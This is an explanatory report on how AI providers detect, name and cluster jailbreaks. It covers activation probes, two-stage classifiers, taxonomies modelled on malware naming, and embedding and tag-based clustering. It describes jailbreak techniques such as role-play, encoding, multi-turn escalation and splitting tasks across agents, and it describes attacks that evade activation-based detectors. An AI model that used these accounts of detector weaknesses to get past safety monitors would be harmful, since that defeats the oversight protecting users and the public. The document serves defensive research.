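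A false alarm does less damage if it leads only to a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that works this way. A classifier that uses very little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The system refuses only if their combined score is high enough. In a month's trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first classifier passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05%. At 10 million exchanges a day, this would mean 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals, including any justified ones.

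### Reading the model's activations

The first stage in Anthropic's system is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input instead of the text. Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

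Anthropic trained both stages on artificial conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the system can stop a jailbreak on those subjects even if nobody has catalogued it. The system evaluates each answer together with the prompt, because an earlier version that evaluated them separately missed answers in coded language. The probe and the larger classifier tend to make different errors, and averaging their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone.

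Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several designs with Gemini models that read the text and gave a verdict. A basic probe averages its score over the whole input, so a short harmful request almost disappears in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens. The design that the researchers selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. All the probes in this table learned only from short inputs and conversations:

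| Error rate | Basic averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Missed attacks that a model had rewritten as stories | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| False alarms on harmless multi-turn security discussions | 8% | 11% | 20% |

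The selected probe beat the full language model on long prompts and known jailbreaks, but it missed twice as many of the attacks that were spread over several turns or rewritten as stories. A combined system ran Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's score was inconclusive, which happened in about 8% of cases. It made fewer errors than either alone, at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The margins of error were wide.

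Probes can also seem better at recognising new attacks than they are. Fomin (2026, *When Benchmarks Lie*) trained probes on 18 public datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. The usual test holds back some prompts from each dataset. On that test, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996, meaning it had a 99.6% chance of scoring a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. When Fomin held back a whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. The drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165 across four models.

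Many datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a detector can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to name the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. JailbreaksOverTime may have the same weakness, since nearly all its jailbreaks come from forums and nearly all its harmless prompts come from WildChat.

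Fomin's probe still did better than some text classifiers on sources that were new to it. It caught 59.5% of jailbreaks with its threshold set to flag 3.7% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard, Meta's text-based safety classifier, caught 28.9% while flagging 3.0% of harmless prompts. But LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly worded harmful requests, compared with the probe's 64.7%, so neither could fully replace the other.

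AUC can also hide failures at the low false positive rates that a provider needs. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on four open-weight models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. The detectors all use the models' internal signals. The researchers first set each detector's threshold on curated prompts so that it flagged 5% of them. One detector, MTK, then flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. When they reset the thresholds on real users' prompts to allow only 1% false positives, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

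The averages hid families of attacks that went almost entirely undetected. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one family but caught only 0.2% of its attacks at a 5% false positive rate, because their scores lay just below the threshold. MTK judges prompts by comparing them with stored examples, so the researchers replaced some of those examples with prompts from that family. Detection of the family rose to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the target family, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A provider that updates such a detector for a new jailbreak therefore has to retest it on all the old ones.

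Tehabsim and colleagues also tried a much simpler check, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught every attack in that family on three of the four models but did poorly on jailbreaks written in fluent language.

Activations can also be used to interrupt an attack. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found activation patterns that distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts in several open models, then made a model skip the layers where those patterns were strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training and left the answers to 94% of harmless prompts intact. Disrupting 6% of ordinary requests would be far too much for a commercial service.

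### Attackers who adapt

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers know nothing about the detector and put the whole attack into a single prompt. Tehabsim and colleagues also used only published attacks that nobody had adjusted to beat the detectors. Their detection rates were low, and the rates for adjusted attacks would, if anything, be lower.

An attacker who knows how a detector works can search for prompts that it misses. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that attacks designed with knowledge of one activation-based detector succeeded up to 53% of the time in settings where its developers had reported no successes. Against a replacement that checks several layers, such attacks succeeded 7% of the time. Kramár and colleagues say that their own improvements do little to stop adaptive attacks.

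Anthropic's combined system has the best results against people who were trying to beat it. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in sufficient detail. These results cover only weapons of mass destruction. Experts outside the paid programme had found universal jailbreaks in an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

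### Attacks spread over many messages

A user can also approach a harmful request gradually, so that no single message looks dangerous. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes from such attacks that a detector has to read the whole conversation. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested this by replaying recorded conversations. When its detector read only the current message, it missed 6.3% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 51% of harmless ones. When it also read all the user's earlier messages, it missed 4.2% and wrongly flagged 22%, which is still more harmless conversations than any provider could refuse.

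Reading a long conversation in full at every turn takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), by Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler, describes a detector that reduces this by turning each message into a short numerical summary. A second component looks for patterns across the summaries and returns to the detailed text only where necessary. On 14,038 conversations, the detector scored 0.94 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. This was 0.07 better than Claude Opus 4.7, with half the false positive rate. A test set with many attacks makes F1 higher than it would be on real traffic, for the reason shown in the base-rate example.

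Even the full conversation may not reveal a jailbreak when the model works as an agent. *Magnet* (2026) studied harmful tasks that a user divides among separate agents, each of which sees only one piece. The approach worked against some models, but success varied widely by model and task. *Magnet* therefore argues for monitoring each user or organisation across all sessions. The provider would also have to recognise which sessions belong together.

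With agents, the timing of an alarm also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) counts an alarm as correct only if it comes after the evidence of harm has appeared, so a monitor can't get a perfect score for speed by flagging every user's opening message. The alarm must also come no later than the harmful action, so a monitor gets no credit for noticing an attack that the agent has already carried out.

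### From an alarm to a new technique

A classifier that looks for dangerous content may block a new jailbreak without indicating that the technique is new. Analysts who want to record the technique, or train a detector on it, still have to find it among the other alarms.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that searches live traffic for unfamiliar forms of jailbreak and for kinds of harm that its safety classifier does not yet cover. For each confirmed failure, one AI agent writes matching harmful and harmless examples. A second agent checks them and concentrates on those that the current classifier gets wrong, and a third trains a new version and decides what to do next. Over six rounds, the threats the system found included three jailbreak techniques and three neglected kinds of harm. The system can produce many training examples from one failure, so unlike self-training,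 it does not have to wait for a new technique to become common.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a statistical method that compares a prompt with jailbreaks from each known source and flags it if it is too unusual to fit any of them. The method does not establish whether the prompt works, so a test like active monitoring would have to follow. It also needs a collection of known jailbreaks already sorted by source. If the sorting is poor, a familiar jailbreak may look new, or a new one may look like a variant of an old one.

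## Naming and classifying families: what malware research teaches

A provider can't decide whether a jailbreak is new without a list of the families it already knows, and two providers can't compare lists unless they know which names mean the same thing. Antivirus companies have struggled with both problems almost since the first computer viruses appeared. Vesselin Bontchev, an antivirus researcher, tells of a user who ran several scanners on her computer and found the same virus under five names: Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish. She thought she had five viruses, and when she removed one and the scanners stopped reporting the others, she concluded that the others were hiding.

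### The CARO scheme

In 1991, Bontchev and two colleagues drew up a naming scheme for CARO, an informal group of antivirus researchers. The scheme groups malware into families by how much code the programs share, and gives every variant its own name, however small the difference. In Win32/MyDoom.BQ, for example, Win32 is the platform (32-bit Windows), MyDoom is the family and BQ is the variant. Researchers assign the variant letters in order of discovery, from A to Z and then from AA onwards. A full name can also include the type of malware, such as virus or trojan, and a few other details.

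Earlier naming systems had failed. Some researchers named viruses after places, but researchers in different places often discovered the same virus independently, so one program ended up with several names. Others named viruses after their payload, which in malware means whatever the program does besides spreading. This grouped unrelated programs together. For example, two quite different viruses played the tune "Yankee Doodle". Grouping viruses by similar code was more useful because antivirus companies can usually detect and remove similarly written programs in similar ways.

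Under the scheme, a scanner that can't tell Foo.A from Foo.B should report only the family, Foo. If a program fits several types, researchers use the worst one, so a virus that also releases other malware counts only as a virus.

### Why vendors still disagreed

CARO's rules cover how to build a name, but not which name a particular sample should have. Two companies could call the same virus MyDoom.BQ and MyDoom.ED, and both would be following the scheme. To agree on one name, they would have needed a shared reference collection of all known malware and experts to maintain it. Bontchev writes that nearly everyone with the necessary skill already worked for an antivirus company and had no time.

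The volume of malware made this worse. By the mid-2000s, researchers knew of nearly 250,000 malicious programs, and more than 5,000 new ones often appeared in a month. Lab staff who added detections to a product usually lacked the expertise to classify what they had detected. Once a name had appeared in press releases and manuals, correcting it was expensive. Variant letters caused the most confusion. New families were rare enough for companies to agree on names, but several new variants could appear in a day, and each company assigned its own letters.

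CARO had no power to enforce its naming scheme. Microsoft says it follows the scheme, but according to G DATA's *Taming the mess of AV detection names* (2019), most vendors use similar components with their own terminology and order.

### Deriving one name from many labels

Researchers often need a single family name for a malware sample that dozens of antivirus products have labelled differently. *AVCLASS* (Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that works out this name from the labels alone.

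AVClass first discards duplicate labels, because two products with exactly the same label have probably copied it. It cuts off endings that contain rule numbers and codes, splits the rest into words and removes generic ones such as "trojan" and "adware". The researchers found these generic words by taking samples from known families and looking for words that appeared in the labels of more than eight families. The program then replaces aliases with one standard name. It treats one name as an alias of another if more than 94% of the samples with the first name also have the second. Finally, it counts how many products use each remaining name, drops any name that only one product uses and chooses the most common, even if it doesn't have a majority.

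In one example, ten products labelled the same piece of adware. After the cleaning steps, Solimba had three votes, and Firseria and Outbrowse had two each. AVClass listed Solimba as an alias of Firseria, so Firseria won by five votes to two.

The researchers tested AVClass on five collections that earlier studies had sorted into families. The F1 scores below range from 0 to 100. A high score means the program rarely merges different families or splits one up.

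| Collection | Vote on the full, uncleaned labels | AVClass with automatic lists of generic words and aliases | AVClass with handmade lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 56.6 | 93.9 | 91.8 |
| Malheur | 84.2 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| MalGenome | 88.3 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| Malsign | 26.9 | 79.0 | 90.5 |
| Malicia | 4.6 | 62.3 | 79.2 |

The Drebin result makes AVClass look more accurate than it is, because the team behind that collection had used antivirus labels to sort it. The Malicia result was poor largely because AVClass had failed to recognize "smartfortress" as an alias for winwebsec, a family that made up 59% of the samples. Adding the alias by hand raised the score by 18 points. The MalGenome team had separated six versions of the DroidKungFu family, which antivirus labels do not distinguish. When Sebastián and colleagues treated the six as one family, AVClass scored 92.6.

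AVClass also can't recover a family that nobody has named. It found no name for 19.2% of the 7.25 million samples in the largest collection, usually because the labels contained only generic words. With labels from only four vendors, that share rose to 77.9%.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

Antivirus labels are hard to compare partly because they mix a program's ancestry with its behaviour. One label may contain a family name, a platform and a word such as "downloader", in no fixed order. Jailbreak names can cause the same confusion. Two people may invent role-play templates independently, so a shared technique doesn't prove a common origin. Templates with a common origin may also use different techniques, because users can rewrite one so often that it no longer relies on its original technique.

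To write prompts for FAR.AI's test of four models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues usually took an idea from a published jailbreak and wrote a new version, because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). An analyst comparing texts might see no connection between the old and new versions, while one comparing techniques would group them together. Either kind of similarity can define a family, so analysts should record technique and ancestry separately and state which one defines the family.

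Providers also need a table of aliases so that each company can keep its own names. AVClass can find aliases automatically because many products label the same samples. Providers could do the same for jailbreaks only if they labelled a common set of prompts, and even then someone should check the largest families by hand, as the winwebsec case shows.

Classification schemes change over time, so every label should include the version of the scheme used to assign it. CARO once had a "kit" type for virus construction kits, but later replaced it with a broader type, "tool". Anyone counting kits by type across that change would have seen the count fall to zero only because the label had changed.

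### What jailbreak taxonomies sort by

Some taxonomies sort jailbreaks by how the prompt manipulates the model. The one in *Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, draws on earlier research and a red-teaming exercise at Sapienza University of Rome. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students attacked a small Italian-English model in 1,364 conversations and succeeded in 185. The taxonomy has seven families of techniques, with up to two levels below them.

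*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also sorts jailbreaks by manipulation, but assigns each to exactly one of the lowest-level categories, or leaves. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues developed the taxonomy for MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. It has four main branches. Perturbation rewords or misspells a request while keeping its meaning. Encoding abuse hides the request in a code or an unusual format. Overt carriers openly try to override the rules, for instance by assigning the model a persona. Composition and ordering covers attacks that depend on how the parts of a prompt fit together.

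*From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, by Zhou, Sun and Meng, sorts 43 published methods by the model weakness each one exploits. This should help a provider choose a remedy. For example, a provider could use more varied training data to fill a gap in the training, or check finished answers if the model keeps producing harmful content once it has started. But this classification depends on theories about why each method works, which later research may change, whereas an analyst can see directly that a prompt uses a cipher.

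Hong and colleagues first classify attacks by the attacker's access. Black-box attacks use only the public interface, while white-box attacks need access to the model's internal workings. Timm and colleagues classify the parts of a jailbreak rather than the whole. A core strategy carries the harmful request, an augmentation adds pressure or context, a transformation changes the form of the text, and a follow-up is a fixed message sent after the model's first answer. They collected 67 parts, which could combine to form more than 100 million different prompts.

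| Taxonomy | Basis for sorting | Main categories | Labels for each jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giarrusso and colleagues | How the prompt manipulates the model | Impersonation, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals, data poisoning | As many as apply |
| Maple and colleagues | How a single prompt manipulates the model | Perturbation, encoding abuse, overt carriers, composition and ordering | Exactly one |
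| Zhou and colleagues | Weakness in the model | Gaps in training data, learned human behaviour, limited attention, dependence on how an answer begins | As many as apply |
| Hong and colleagues | Attacker's access, then method | Black-box and white-box attacks | As many as apply |
| Timm and colleagues | Role of each part | Core strategies, augmentations, transformations, follow-ups | One for each part |

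MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which covers attacks on AI systems in general, is more useful for placing a jailbreak within a larger attack than for telling one jailbreak family from another. Taxonomies of harm, which separate categories such as weapons and fraud, don't help distinguish families either, because the same jailbreak template can be used for many kinds of request.

### One combined jailbreak in three schemes

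Consider a jailbreak that gives the model a role to play, encodes the harmful request and escalates over several turns. Three of the taxonomies would classify it as follows:

| Part | Maple and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Overt carriers | Impersonation | Exploiting the model's own behaviour, or concealing intent |
| Encoding | Encoding abuse | Obfuscation | Obfuscation and encoding |
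| Several turns | Outside the taxonomy | Data poisoning | Multi-turn techniques |
| Whole jailbreak | No category | Three labels | At least three labels |

Maple and colleagues would exclude the jailbreak because it takes more than one turn. If the attacker put everything into a single message, an analyst would have to decide whether role-play or encoding was the dominant technique. If neither clearly dominates, the taxonomy has no place for the jailbreak yet. Another analyst might choose composition and ordering, since that branch includes requests set within a scenario.

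The two taxonomies with multiple labels also disagree about what "data poisoning" means. Giarrusso and colleagues use it for a conversation that a user gradually fills with harmful or false material. Maple and colleagues, like most security researchers, use it for tampering with training data, which they exclude. If two providers matched their records by category name alone, they would combine two unrelated kinds of attack. An alias table therefore has to record names with more than one meaning, in addition to synonyms.

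The taxonomies also differ in how they classify the technique of splitting a request into harmless-looking fragments. Giarrusso and colleagues include it under cognitive overload, Hong and colleagues under prompt modification, and Maple and colleagues under composition and ordering. A provider that kept only the top-level label would lose the information needed to match these three classifications.

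### How consistently people apply the labels

A taxonomy is of little use for sharing if two analysts give the same jailbreak different labels. Maple and colleagues require consistent labelling, and support it by using only one criterion to divide each category. In Zhou and colleagues' study, all three authors labelled every method independently and then settled their differences by discussion. This probably improved the final labels, but we can't tell from the agreed labels how often the three first disagreed, and an analyst at another company wouldn't have been part of the discussion.

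People can agree closely on a simpler question, as Shen and colleagues' three labellers did when separating jailbreaks from other forum prompts. Choosing among dozens of techniques is much harder, at least for a language model. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 91 conversations that had ended in a successful jailbreak, without the jailbroken model's final answer, and asked which techniques the user had applied. On average, GPT-5 found only 22% of the families that human annotators had recorded, and 26% when its instructions included the taxonomy. The taxonomy helped more with the simpler task of recognising the same conversations as jailbreak attempts, raising GPT-5's success rate from 66% to 78%.

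Newer models may do better, but a provider shouldn't rely on automatic labels until it has compared them with its analysts' labels. It should also have two analysts separately label the same sample of jailbreaks, and measure how often they agree before they discuss their answers.

### One label or several

Single labels make counting simple, because the category counts add up to the total. Maple and colleagues also want single labels for a benchmark they are preparing, because informal collections contain too many well-known role-play templates. With single labels, they can choose a balanced number of prompts from each category. Prompts that fit two categories would also make the benchmark seem to cover more than it does.

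A provider tracking real attacks has to record prompts that don't fit the categories, which a benchmark's designers can leave out. Many attacks combine techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues' figures add up to 2,296 family labels for 1,364 conversations, even though 110 of those conversations used no technique. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 31 of the 43 methods exploit more than one of the four weaknesses.

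Suppose a provider collects 100 jailbreaks, of which 30 use only role-play, 20 only encoding, 30 both and 20 neither. If each jailbreak gets one label, analysts who favour role-play in mixed cases will label 60 as role-play, while those who favour encoding will label only 30 that way. A change of analyst could therefore make role-play appear to double or halve. If analysts tag every technique a jailbreak uses, role-play appears in 60 and encoding in 50, whichever they consider more important.

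Tags also allow a provider to study combinations of techniques. In the Sapienza exercise, the most effective pair was supplying or dictating the beginning of the model's answer and mixing legitimate goals with harmful ones. Together they succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%), compared with about 14% of all conversations. The sample is small, but nobody could have made the comparison if each conversation had only one label.

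Multiple tags can make trends and success rates harder to interpret. A thorough analyst may add five tags where a hurried one adds two, so an apparent rise in a technique may only reflect more careful work. A technique may also look effective only because attackers often combine it with a stronger one. Providers should be cautious about ranking whole categories in any case, because Hong and colleagues found that leaving out a single method could reverse one category's advantage over another.

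The best solution is probably to store all the tags and use a written rule to choose one main label from them. One possible rule, based on Timm and colleagues' distinction between parts, is to choose the label for the part that carries the harmful request. Role-play would be the main label if the request is part of the scene that the model has to act out, but a secondary tag if the persona only sets the tone for a later request. Where two parts could qualify, a fixed order of priority, like CARO's rule of choosing the worst type, would determine the main label. Providers could then count by main label and recalculate old counts whenever they changed the rule.

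### When to declare a new family

CARO's rules and those of Maple and colleagues suggest how an analyst can tell a new family from another variant of a known one. The first step is to remove whatever disguises the text. Bontchev tells researchers to decrypt and unpack malware before comparing it, because the same program can look very different when packed differently. For a jailbreak, this means decoding and translating the prompt and taking out the payload. But the encoding may be what gets the jailbreak past the safeguards, so the analyst should still record it as a technique.

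Under CARO's rules, a new payload, a new trigger or a different author does not justify a new family. The same should apply to jailbreaks that differ only in the harmful request, the persona's name, the target model or the person posting the prompt.

Next, the analyst looks for ancestors. CARO puts two programs in the same family if they share a large amount of code, or if a third program is closely related to both. The second rule is useful when users have rewritten a template many times and the analyst has found an intermediate version. But it can also group two prompts that no longer have anything in common, because a long chain of small changes connects them. The next section covers ways to measure similarity.

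If the jailbreak has no known ancestor, the analyst has to find out what makes it work. The analyst can, for example, remove its parts one at a time and test what remains, repeating each test because a jailbreak may fail by chance. If it still works without the unfamiliar part, it is probably a variant of something known. If it stops working and no existing category describes that part, the analyst has a good case for defining a new family based on technique.

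Maple and colleagues require at least one real example for each category, and they classify reusable methods, not individual prompts. An analyst can check whether a universal template is reusable by trying it with other payloads. For a narrow jailbreak, the analyst could instead try different wordings of the same request.

Getting past an existing defence is weaker evidence of novelty, because a reworded variant may escape a classifier that has learned the old wording too closely. CARO aimed to group programs that antivirus companies could remove in the same way. Providers can similarly ask whether stopping a jailbreak requires a different kind of defence, or only more examples of the kind they already have. Publicity is even weaker evidence. Maple and colleagues have a fast route for considering attacks that get wide press coverage or spread quickly among practitioners, but they document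 those attacks separately from those found through their literature search.

An analyst who isn't sure can use a temporary name. CARO allowed this for viruses that nobody had yet analysed, provided researchers replaced the name as soon as possible. For the permanent name, CARO advises against using the date or place of discovery, or the name the creator chose, which may flatter the creator. A jailbreak's name should also leave out the payload and the target model, because the next user can change either in seconds.

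## Grouping jailbreaks by algorithm

A collection of jailbreaks soon becomes too large for analysts to compare every new prompt with every old one, so software has to do the first sorting. It removes duplicates, takes out the payload and converts what remains into a form it can compare. It then measures how similar the jailbreaks are and groups similar ones into clusters. Each cluster is only a candidate family, and an analyst has to decide whether its members share a technique, an origin or nothing important.

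Removing duplicates can greatly shrink a collection. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections, with 868,374 records in total, and found that 48.8% were exact copies. One group of datasets shrank from 321,888 records to 4,190. A provider should still store the date and account for each copy, because the copies show how far a template has spread.

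### Why the payload has to come out

Embeddings group texts by meaning, and much of a jailbreak prompt's meaning lies in what it asks for. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) clustered the embeddings of harmful requests about cyberattacks, without any jailbreak templates around them. It used 14 clusters, one for each category of cyberattack the researchers had defined by hand, and found that the clusters supported those categories. Inside jailbreak templates, the same requests would tend to pull the embeddings towards their subject, so a role-play about malware could end up near an encoded question about malware and far from the same role-play about drugs.

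Damianakis and Psounis therefore replaced each payload with a placeholder before comparing templates. In their largest source, each of 400 requests appeared in five different templates, so an embedding model could have grouped those five by their shared request. The placeholder did not remove every trace of the request's subject, because the templates also named a software tool, and each tool name matched one request.

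Stripping out the request matters less when the request is short and the template around it is long and fixed. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) found that embeddings of prompts built from the same fixed template stayed in a compact cluster even when the request changed. Stripping matters more for short templates and for prompts that weave the request into a story, which are also the hardest to strip. If a narrow jailbreak has no separate request to remove, an analyst can replace the words specific to its subject with general ones.

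### Four ways to represent a jailbreak

| Representation | What it groups well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate text | Edited copies of one template | Paraphrases and translations |
| Embeddings | Prompts with similar meaning and style | The same technique in a different style |
| Technique descriptions | Prompts that use the same method in different words | Techniques that the describing model overlooks |
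| Internal activations | Prompts with a similar effect on one model | Differences between techniques that affect the model similarly |

Near-duplicate matching is the simplest method. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applied it to attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions to protect a virtual bank account and try to get into other players' accounts by writing attacks. The researchers listed every run of five consecutive characters in each attack. They measured the similarity of two attacks as the number of runs found in both divided by the number found in either (Jaccard similarity), which they estimated from short fingerprints to save computing time. The software took the attacks in order of appearance and compared each with the first member of every existing family. An attack joined the family whose first member was most similar if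 the similarity was at least 0.6, and otherwise started a new family.

The software sorted 271,378 distinct texts into 121,226 families, an average of just over two each. The families were reliable but too narrow. A research assistant who did not know how the pairs had been chosen read 130 pairs from within families and judged that 98% used the same technique. The assistant also read 30 pairs that the software had separated but would have joined at a threshold of 0.5. All 30 looked like edited copies, and 73% used the same technique.

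Embeddings can detect paraphrases, but they also reflect features unrelated to technique. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 templates by technique, then checked whether clusters of embeddings matched the labels. They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which averages 0 for random groupings and is 1 for identical ones. An ordinary embedding scored 0.137. When they instructed the same embedding model to represent the text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic, the score rose to 0.387.

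Even then, a template's source strongly affected which cluster it fell into. Two templates that used exactly the same techniques but came from different datasets shared a cluster only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random pairs. A provider that pooled jailbreaks from several forums could therefore get clusters that reflect each forum's writing style.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used embeddings only to find out what attackers wanted and whom they targeted. To identify techniques, the researchers gave a language model a written description of each one and had it estimate whether the description fitted the prompt. They then reviewed the labels by hand.

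### Mining techniques from user chats

A language model can also write the descriptions. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) used this method in *WildTeaming at Scale* to collect jailbreak tactics from two public sets of chatbot conversations. They started with conversations that a moderation tool had flagged and kept those whose prompts drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, which left 16,854 prompts. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. They then had GPT-4 read every prompt, extract the plain request and list the tactics, including any not among the 35. For each tactic, GPT-4 quoted the relevant words and explained why the tactic applied, and it defined each new one.

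GPT-4 listed 105,438 tactics, about six per prompt. Many were the same idea under different names, so the researchers merged tactics whose definitions had similar embeddings, which left 5,688 clusters. Earlier research had not systematically documented some of these tactics, such as disguising harmful content as humour.

The 5,688 clusters are too many to use as a list of families. They group tactics, not whole prompts, so a typical prompt belongs to about six of them, and their number depends on the similarity threshold. The paper also concludes that ordinary chats contain a richer set of tactics than existing jailbreak collections. One such collection, DAN, yielded only 510 clusters, but the chats supplied 25 times as many prompts.

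Newer work uses stronger models and often a fixed list of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a list of 34 and had it identify every one that a template used and quote the words that showed each one. Its labels agreed closely with one researcher's independent labels for 300 records (an F1 score of 0.92). GPT-5 did much worse in the Sapienza exercise, but the tasks were different. The Sapienza annotators labelled whole conversations, while Damianakis and Psounis's 34 techniques are all visible in the text and come with detailed rules for borderline cases.

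A fixed list keeps labels consistent but misses techniques that aren't on it. An open-ended search can find those techniques, though it gives many of them several names. A provider could combine the two by labelling from the list first, then asking the model to describe anything not on it. Other researchers have condensed such descriptions into small dictionaries of adversarial skills, which the next section covers.

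### Different wording, shared mechanism

Researchers can use a model's activations to compare how jailbreaks affect it. The patterns that Kadali and Papalexakis used to detect jailbreaks do not sort them into families. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) compared 26 individual types of jailbreak, using 352 harmful requests.

For each effective type of jailbreak, the researchers recorded a model's activations at the end of a request, once with the jailbreak and once without, and subtracted one from the other. They averaged the differences over 282 requests to get a "jailbreak vector". Both versions contained the same request, so the subtraction largely removed the request's own influence.

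The vectors pointed in broadly similar directions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.49 and 0.66 on the four main models. To test whether the similarity mattered, the researchers reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting one type's vector from the model's activations. On Vicuna 13B, the success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 13%, depending on the vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same size reduced it only to 66%. The vector for GCG, whose prompts end in gibberish, stopped every jailbreak in the test on three models, even role-play ones.

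Part of the shared mechanism is that jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component from the vectors, the jailbreaks' success rate on Vicuna 13B rose from 2% to 48%, so the rest of the vector still blocked about half of them. On a fourth model, MPT 7B, removing the component made almost no difference.

Grouping jailbreaks by wording may therefore greatly overstate the number of separate weaknesses in a model. Ten families that look unrelated might need only one fix, if a provider could apply it without harming the model. The subtraction, however, lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points. Wording is still useful for tracing who copied a template from whom, and for training classifiers that read only text.

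Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, concluded instead that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the model. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether each jailbreak would succeed. The probes were right 70% to more than 80% of the time on methods they had been trained on. When the researchers left one method out of the training data at a time, average accuracy on that method was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing.

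Both findings can be true. Ball and colleagues show that removing a common component stops many jailbreaks, so those jailbreaks depend on it, but the component may not be enough to predict which attempts will succeed. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect. Both teams used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026. Providers would also find it hard to share jailbreak families based on activations, because each model has its own internal representations.

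### From similarities to clusters

Once the software has measured similarity, it needs a rule for forming groups. Suppose an analyst has tagged three jailbreaks with their techniques:

- A: role-play and refusal suppression (telling the model not to refuse)
- B: role-play, refusal suppression and encoding
- C: encoding and translation

Jaccard similarity works on tags as it does on runs of characters:

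| Pair | Tags in both | Tags in either | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| B and C | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| A and C | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If the software joins jailbreaks with a similarity of at least 0.5, it finds two families, {A, B} and {C}. At a threshold of 0.25, the result depends on the rule for joining clusters. Under single linkage, a jailbreak joins a cluster if it is similar enough to any one member, so B links all three into a single family even though A and C have no technique in common. Average linkage uses the average similarity between clusters. C's average similarity to A and B is 1/8, so it stays separate.

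The founder method's results can also depend on the order of arrival. At a threshold of 0.25, if A arrives first, B joins it and C founds a second family. If B arrives first, A and C both join it, forming one family.

Very common tags also inflate similarity scores. Damianakis and Psounis found that 99% of their templates manipulated the instruction itself, often with just a plain command. Adding a "plain command" tag to A, B and C would raise every similarity in the table, and the similarity between A and C would go from 0 to 1/5. An analyst should leave out such tags or give them less weight.

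### Testing the clusters

If analysts have already sorted a sample by hand, the adjusted Rand index shows how closely the software agrees with them. It counts the pairs of jailbreaks that both groupings put together, then corrects for chance:

ARI = (observed pairs − expected pairs) / (maximum pairs − expected pairs)

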